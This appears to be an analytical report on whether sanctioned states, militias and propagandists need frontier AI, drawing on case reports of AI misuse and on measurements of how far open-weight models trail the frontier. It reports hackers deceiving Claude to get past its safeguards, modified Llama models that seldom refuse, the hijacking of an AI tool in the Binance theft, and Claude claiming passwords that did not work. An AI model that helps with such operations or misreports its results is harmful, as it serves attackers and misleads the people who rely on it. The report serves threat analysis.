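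The Pentagon could therefore do without Claude, but it replaced one frontier model with others. It never tried to run Maven on a two-year-old model or an open-weight one, which would have been a much better test of the claim that frontier models are needed. Michael gave the risk of getting stuck with a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier" as a reason for using several suppliers, so he clearly believes the best models matter.

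A frontier model is also less useful when the software around it is poor. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, which could not run the official's own agents or connect to an email inbox. If that twelvefold difference is close to typical, an army with a slightly older model and fewer restrictions could easily get more done than one using a frontier model on such a platform.

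A sanctioned government or an armed group could not switch suppliers as the Pentagon did. The Pentagon had several other American suppliers competing for its business and the budget to rebuild its systems. A weaker actor that loses its only source of a closed model may have no other supplier, so it has good reason to build on an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, even if that model performs less well.

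### Models made for war

Several startups used the dispute to argue that the military needs language models of its own. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine who co-founded Smack Technologies, says that general models can't do the detailed calculations of time and distance that a large raid requires, such as where each munition must be at a given moment and which sensor must be watching. He rightly notes that nobody has a training set for World War Three, but his own models lack one too. Specialised models are more promising for routine jobs such as maintenance and supply, because armies have plenty of records of that work.

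Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defence AI company IntelliGenesis, says that big models tend to tell users what they want to hear. This is especially harmful when a planner hopes that a campaign will work. His company is trying to make language models challenge users' assumptions, but this behaviour depends on training and instructions, so frontier developers could do the same.

The strongest argument for modest systems is that forces in the field may be unable to reach a frontier model. Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, told Defense One that a model 85 percent as capable that runs on a poor battlefield network "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach". Iran's attacks on data centres support his point, though he has a financial stake in it and the 85 percent is his own illustration. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access to its models only through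 the cloud, which the company presents as a safeguard against their use inside weapons. The Pentagon's answer is to move the computers closer to the field. Stanley described plans for portable data centres that draw up to a megawatt and would keep working when disconnected. That would be enough power for a large model, but few besieged forces could spare it.

Williams also said that these startups mostly adapt open-source models for classified networks and particular jobs, rather than trying to train better models than OpenAI's. If that approach works for American special forces, a sanctioned state with competent engineers can download the same models and try it too.

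## Case reports of hackers, propagandists and weaker belligerents

Hackers, propagandists and sanctioned states already use downloaded models, and some also use closed models that they aren't supposed to have. Outsiders know about this mostly from case reports, in which an AI company, a security firm or a government describes an operation it has found. A case report can show that something has happened at least once, but not how common it is, and investigators often lose track of an operation before they learn what it achieved.

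### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

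People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for flaws to sorting the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. At 10 minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once. Anthropic's estimate that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort implies four to nine attacks per person.

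Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

The campaign shows that a frontier company's model can save skilled hackers a lot of labour, but not that they needed one. The group was well funded and relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, and a state with enough hackers could have done the same work by hand. The best open-weight models now do better in AISI's tests than any model the group could have used in September 2025, so an imitator today might not need Claude.

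Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist paid nothing for Claude because the whole campaign ran on access stolen from Anthropic's customers.

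In another case, which bears directly on the war in Ukraine, a Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of its work, including to rebuild its malware whenever security products began to detect it. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. A large general model helped Russia steal the design of a small, specialised one. Russia could use the design to copy the system or find ways to fool it, but nobody has shown publicly that it has done either.

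The hackers in these newer cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. So unless Anthropic missed some cases, even hackers who gained access to a frontier company's service generally had to use its less capable models.

### Open models and resold access

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Most began as software for authorised security tests. The NCSC says attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's closed models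 without its permission, often through stolen or fake accounts.

Attacks with open models support the case for modest systems, but attackers who buy access from a reseller may be using a frontier model for which they could never get an account. Without a count of how many attackers use each source, the finding doesn't settle which kind of model matters more.

The NCSC's other findings support the case for modest systems. Martin writes that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools could do nothing a typical attacker couldn't do before. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers access they could use later. One framework, Artex,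 was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October.

The NCSC learns about many of these attacks from the organisations that suffer them. It says the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so it probably knows about most of the clumsy attackers but misses some of the careful ones. A military hacking unit would try hard to avoid detection.

Illicit access is also unreliable. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets for custom models, hacking services and models with their safeguards defeated. But Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords. A sanctioned government that bought from such a seller would expose its plans to criminals and might not get the model it paid for.

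### The Binance theft

North Korea is one of the world's most heavily sanctioned states, and it steals cryptocurrency to pay for things it can't otherwise buy. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The sum is close to the €6 billion set aside for drones in Europe's planned loan to Ukraine. However, thieves usually lose part of what they steal when exchanges freeze the coins.

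Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new part of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI.

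If Segal is right, North Korea's hackers benefited from AI that someone else had bought, connected to valuable systems and failed to protect, so the theft is weak evidence of which models North Korea has. Richer organisations are likely to have more of these tools, so a weak actor could gain from its opponent's adoption of AI. However, the account comes largely from the victim, and a company that has lost billions has reason to describe the attack as elaborate.

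### What hacking has achieved in war

The best-known wartime cyberattack took place on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's army and police. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May. Viasat published an account of the attack and security researchers analysed the malware, but there is no sign that the hackers used AI.

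The timing was nearly ideal for Russia, but the military effect was apparently small. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first reported a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had relied mainly on land lines and kept the satellite link as a backup. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv failed within weeks.

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) compared the timing of 1,841 cyberattacks with that of more than 26,000 military operations during the fighting in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. If hacking had shaped the battles, the fighting should have changed after waves of cyberattacks. They found little or no such effect, and hackers on both sides had difficulty even responding to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria gave a similar result.

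This method would miss the slow benefits of espionage, such as learning where an enemy builds its drones. Many of the attacks were also crude, like flooding a website with traffic, and all of them predate modern AI. Maschmeyer (2021) offers a reason for the weak results. He argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that a hacking operation can rarely be fast, powerful and well controlled at the same time, because hackers need months of quiet preparation to do serious damage without losing control of its effects.

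AI agents might ease that trade-off by doing weeks of preparation in hours. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals. A faster hacker still has to find a network whose failure would affect a battle, and disable it when troops can take advantage. The AI-assisted hackers described above stole data and money or disrupted services, but nobody has shown that any of them helped an army take or hold ground.

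### CopyCop and DCWeekly

CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, is the clearest example of a war propagandist using a small model. Recorded Future, an American company that tracks hackers and influence operations, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network had added at least 200 sites since March of that year. It attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. One of CopyCop's main aims is to weaken Western support for Ukraine.

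Recorded Future concluded from traces in CopyCop's published articles that CopyCop probably wrote them with modified versions of Llama-3-8B. Meta released this open-weight model in April 2024, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. Other developers had altered the modified versions so that they seldom refused requests, and CopyCop ran them on its own servers.

The network had previously relied on OpenAI's models. With Russian state support, it could presumably have kept using a frontier model through resellers. Its move to a small model more than a year old suggests that it valued freedom from refusals, monitoring and bans more than better writing. That fits the experiments in which small models wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of frontier models.

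DCWeekly, a related site that posed as a Washington newspaper, can be compared before and after it adopted AI. In *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues report that the site mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it started using an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation to rewrite them. They could tell because some published articles still contained parts of the instructions to the model.

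After the change, the site more than doubled its output and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, American readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. Professional journalists had written much of the older material, so this was a fairly demanding comparison. But DCWeekly may have gained money or staff at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase in output. GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, so the site's model was already behind the frontier.

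### Volume, audience and effect

Doubling the number of articles doesn't double the number of readers. DCWeekly's greatest success was a single lie, published in November 2023, that associates of President Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. In December, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who supported aid to Ukraine, complained that some of his colleagues opposed it because they thought people would spend the money on yachts.

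People planned this hoax, which began with a video on an obscure YouTube channel. The AI-written articles mainly helped the site look like a real newspaper. The hoax's effect on policy is hard to measure. Congress delayed the aid for months before approving about $61 billion in April 2024, but a dispute over the Mexican border would have caused much of that delay anyway.

Anthropic's 2026 cases show even more clearly how little the volume of content an operation produces has to do with the size of its audience. The company rates influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stays within one community on one platform, and content in higher categories has spread further. All the operations in the table used Claude.

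| Operation | What Claude produced | Where it appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political operator | Posts in batches of 50 | One platform | One |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and their linked accounts | Two |
| Supporter of a Bangladeshi opposition party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several platforms | Three |
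| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

The French agency produced the most articles, but Anthropic found no sign that they reached anyone beyond the agency's own network. A better model would hardly have helped, because the agency's problem was finding readers. The Russian operator had the widest reach because he supplied a radio station that people already listened to. According to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner mercenary group had created and funded the station in 2017.

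Anthropic stopped some of these operations before they could build an audience, so the low ratings partly reflect its own intervention. The scale also measures only how far content spreads, so a high rating doesn't show that listeners in the Central African Republic came to view Russia more favorably.

### Iran's use of Claude

Anthropic also found a user linked to Iran who was preparing recommendations for attacks on US naval forces. Claude helped the user build software that gathered public information about the positions and crews of ships and aircraft and turned it into targeting handbooks. Claude also compiled known flaws in the kinds of equipment that ships carry. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) covered the case while the United States and Iran were still at war.

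Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, but other Iranian users got around the restriction by disguising their location, which suggests that it is a weak barrier for a state. Anthropic banned this user and informed the authorities. It is unclear whether Iran used the material in any military operation, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026).

People on both sides of the war used Claude to work on targets. The Americans had it connected to Maven's many sources of intelligence, and had aircraft and missiles ready to strike. The user linked to Iran had public websites, and a warship may have moved by the time somebody reads a handbook about it. Access to the same company's models therefore did little to close the gap in military power between the two countries. It could still have saved Iran's analysts weeks of work, especially on bases and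 other fixed targets.

Iranian state propagandists used Claude too. During the war, one of them attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as CSIS and RAND to make the claims seem more credible. Iran also has ways of getting AI without American companies. Recorded Future (2026) says the technology in Russia's AI-guided drones, and the tactics for using them, could spread to Iran.

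### Rockets, drones and surveillance

A group in northern Yemen came closer to building a weapon. The Houthi movement controls most of that region, though Anthropic does not say whom the group worked for. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket with a flight computer similar to a phone. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. It also wanted to build a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres.

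The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. New rockets often fail, so one failed test proves little. But a working rocket needs a reliable motor, accurate sensors and repeated trials, none of which a language model can supply.

A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They planned for a small language model on each drone to choose whether to attack, observe or return to base. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights.

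In Mali, whose government is fighting several insurgent groups, a consultant with a single Claude subscription built a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Claude helped design and program the platform, but the finished version runs on local models inside the agency. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the development work, but the platform kept running. The group in Yemen also kept a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

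These cases are the best evidence so far that weak actors value large models for weapons engineering. Such actors went to some trouble to get Claude and risked exposure by using it, while CopyCop moved away from such models. One plausible explanation is that small mistakes matter far more in software for a guided rocket than in a fake news article. But none of the cases includes a comparison with an open-weight model, so they don't show how much worse the engineers would have done with one.

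### What these records miss

AI companies can see very little beyond the misuse of their own models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used Claude to write malware, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. That figure covers only hackers who were caught using Claude, and more capable hackers may choose open models because nobody monitors their use.

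Suppose 100 groups use closed models and another 100 run open models on their own machines. If AI companies catch 30 percent of the first group and investigators identify 3 percent of the second, the public record will contain 30 cases with closed models and 3 with open ones. Closed models will look ten times as popular, even though equal numbers of groups use each.

Self-hosted models are hard to identify because a victim sees only the attack, which may look the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says AI often leaves no trace in the data security companies collect. Sophos could prove AI use in one unusual case because the attackers had left their development software on a device it could examine. Similarly, investigators identified CopyCop's models only because the network published its articles without cleaning them up. Sophos concludes that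 AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove, though it sells protection against them.

Case reports also undercount failures, because hackers don't announce when their model gets stuck and victims often never notice an attack that didn't work. Reports from victims therefore make AI look more effective than it is. AI companies see more of the failures, as in Yemen, but they may not learn what happened after a user copied the results and left.

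Anthropic also has a stake in how people read its reports, because the reports support its arguments for restricting access to powerful models and acting against Chinese competitors. But some of the findings make Anthropic look bad, such as its safeguards failing to block requests they should have blocked.

A case report can even name the wrong model. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from customers of its Kimi service to Claude over ten days. If a hacker had used that service rather than a downloaded copy of Kimi, an investigator who found "Kimi" in the hacker's records could mistake Claude's work for that of an open-weight model.

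## Measurements of how far available models trail the frontier

Anyone who can't rely on a frontier company's model has to use one that is older or weaker. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier range from about two to ten months, and much of the difference comes from how analysts measure the gap.

### How to count a lag

Analysts can measure how far an open-weight model trails the frontier by finding the first closed model that reached the same score and counting the time between the two releases. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

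The index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so models from 2023 and 2026 have rarely been tested on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare such models by estimating the skill of every model and the difficulty of every test together, much as one could rank chess players who never met by their results against shared opponents.

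Epoch repeats the comparison for every day in a period and averages the results. The lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, which shortens the measured lag. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag for 2026 would be six months.

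*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), uses a different index and finds a shorter lag for the newest model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days old. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. An army that downloads the best open model and keeps it for a year will therefore end up much further behind than the lag at release suggests.

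Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. A military that refuses to use Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Each solved task therefore cost about 13 percent as much with Ergo. That is a bargain for routine code, but on at least one task in five, Opus passed and Ergo failed.

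The largest open models also need a server. In its launch post, Kimi puts K3.1 Pro in the "3T class", or roughly three trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 1,500 gigabytes, the memory of 47 top gaming graphics cards. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single such card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was six to seven and a half months on two benchmarks and a composite index, but more than 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The estimate is over a year old and assumes fairly short texts. Long chains of reasoning also take up memory, which leaves room only for a smaller model.

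### Why benchmarks flatter the follower

Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, deliberately or by accident, because the questions are on the internet. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The comparison uses only about 110 scores, and the two sets of benchmarks may cover different skills, so the true lag is not necessarily twice the lag on public benchmarks. But Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that small ones are especially likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

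Scores also bunch together near the top of an easy test. On a composite score by the research firm SemiAnalysis, where 100 stands for the best results of the period, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. The small gap may mean that the two models were almost equal or that the tests were too easy to separate them.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing described earlier, it scored 32.2 percent while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A hacking unit that planned for a three-month lag would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to write exploits. Open models may also be further behind in vision than in general. They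 trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### From months to the length of a task

A commander needs to know which jobs a model several months behind the frontier can't do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives one way to work this out. AISI estimates how long each of its short hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models.

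If the length doubles every d months, a follower L months behind can do tasks that are shorter by this factor:

2^(L ÷ d)

AISI estimates that open models trail the frontier at hacking by 4 to 7 months. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, frontier models can do tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. When frontier models can do tasks that take an expert eight hours, open models can do tasks that take roughly three to four and a half hours.

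Other data give similar results. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, based on 291 hacking tasks, that the length of task models can complete doubles every 5.7 months. Available models trail the frontier by the same 5.7 months, so they can complete tasks half as long as frontier models can. For software work, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months, with frontier models completing tasks 1.74 times as long.

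A follower can make up some of the difference by running its model for longer, though a richer opponent can buy more tokens too. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token limit from two million to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. But GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and an open one might get stuck, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulated network.

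### When progress jumps

The formula assumes steady progress, but in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI can't say exactly how much better, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on its index of hacking skill. If, as an illustration, the same were true of task length, a follower 4 to 7 months behind the old trend would be 11 to 14 months behind the new leader. The tasks it could complete would then be 5 to 8 times shorter than the leader's, instead of 1.8 to 2.8 times.

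AISI put GLM-5.2 only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, but CAISI called it "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

AISI said in July that its results couldn't predict whether open models would make the same jump. By autumn Kimi K3.1 Pro had, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while open models became more capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in October. The lag in months therefore changed little, but for about half a year the difference in ability was much larger.

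General progress has also sped up. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It then rose by about 16 points in under seven months, to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A four-month lag is therefore a bigger handicap now than it was in 2025.

Mozilla estimates that the length of software tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open source, and at least one earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In *Prediction*, Dborin expected a frontier open-source model to be released on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

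### What lengthens or shortens the lag

Distillation, or training a weaker model on a frontier model's answers, shortens the lag. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, considers it a major reason why Chinese models have drawn closer to American ones. His example is a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train the Llama model involved. Distillation is cheap for someone who already has a good base model. The Stanford team started with a Llama model that Meta had trained, and the $600 paid for teaching it to follow instructions with answers from an OpenAI model.

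Imitators also need access to the better model, so they can't copy one that a laboratory keeps private. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place staff inside AI companies and arrange exclusive use of any breakthrough model for a period before its public release. If that period lasted three months and imitators still needed four months after the release, the Pentagon's lead would grow from four months to seven.

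Laboratories have models that outsiders can't use, and public measurements mostly leave them out. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His figures therefore understate how far behind a weak actor is when its opponent gets early access to private models.

Developers of open models also affect the lag. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service 12 days before it released the weights. Constantin reports that Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from the training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its gain over the previous version. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could try to train the missing skills back in. The overall improvement came from giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, without building a new base model, so an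 open developer can sometimes catch up quickly.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. That lag is shorter than the American lead in computing power would suggest. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, which should lengthen the lag. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since then has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. They also find that new capacity doubles every nine months, so a sevenfold advantage equals roughly two years of growth.

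The comparison is rough, because several American companies share those chips and use many of them to serve customers. It also doesn't prove that the controls failed, since nobody knows how short the lag would have been without them. The controls can also hinder a sanctioned state that only wants to run a downloaded model, because running one the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro still takes dozens of good chips.

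Some weak actors avoid the lag of open-weight models by using closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI to plan attacks. The militants might be using a very recent model, but they could suddenly lose access to it.

### How long the war lasts

Suppose frontier models reach a given level of capability on the first day of a war. The table shows the share of the war during which a follower would also have reached that level.

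| Length of war | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 67% | 42% | 0% |
| 4 years | 92% | 85% | 75% |

The American bombing campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, too short for any of these followers to catch up. Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine has lasted more than 57 months, so a seven-month delay would cover only about 12 percent of it. But the first months of a war can matter more than later ones, because a government could lose its capital before a delayed capability arrives.

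If the frontier passed the threshold more than a year before the war, all three followers have the capability from the start. This is already the case for steering a drone into a vehicle and writing a plausible news article. It is not yet the case for putting a model as good as today's best on a small drone, which GovAI forecasts is at least one to three years away, and that wait applies to rich and poor armies alike.

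Waiting doesn't help against an opponent that improves at the same rate. At AISI's doubling time, the hacking tasks that the follower's model can complete become almost six times longer in a year, but so do the opponent's, which are still 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

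A side whose models trail the frontier can still exploit delays in updating its opponent's software. Software makers often publish a patch before it reaches users, and attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 used such patches to build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, and the model did not have to find the flaws itself. But it means that an open-weight model can now attack a modern browser before an update arrives. Even a defender whose frontier model found the flaw first would be exposed until the software maker shipped the patch.
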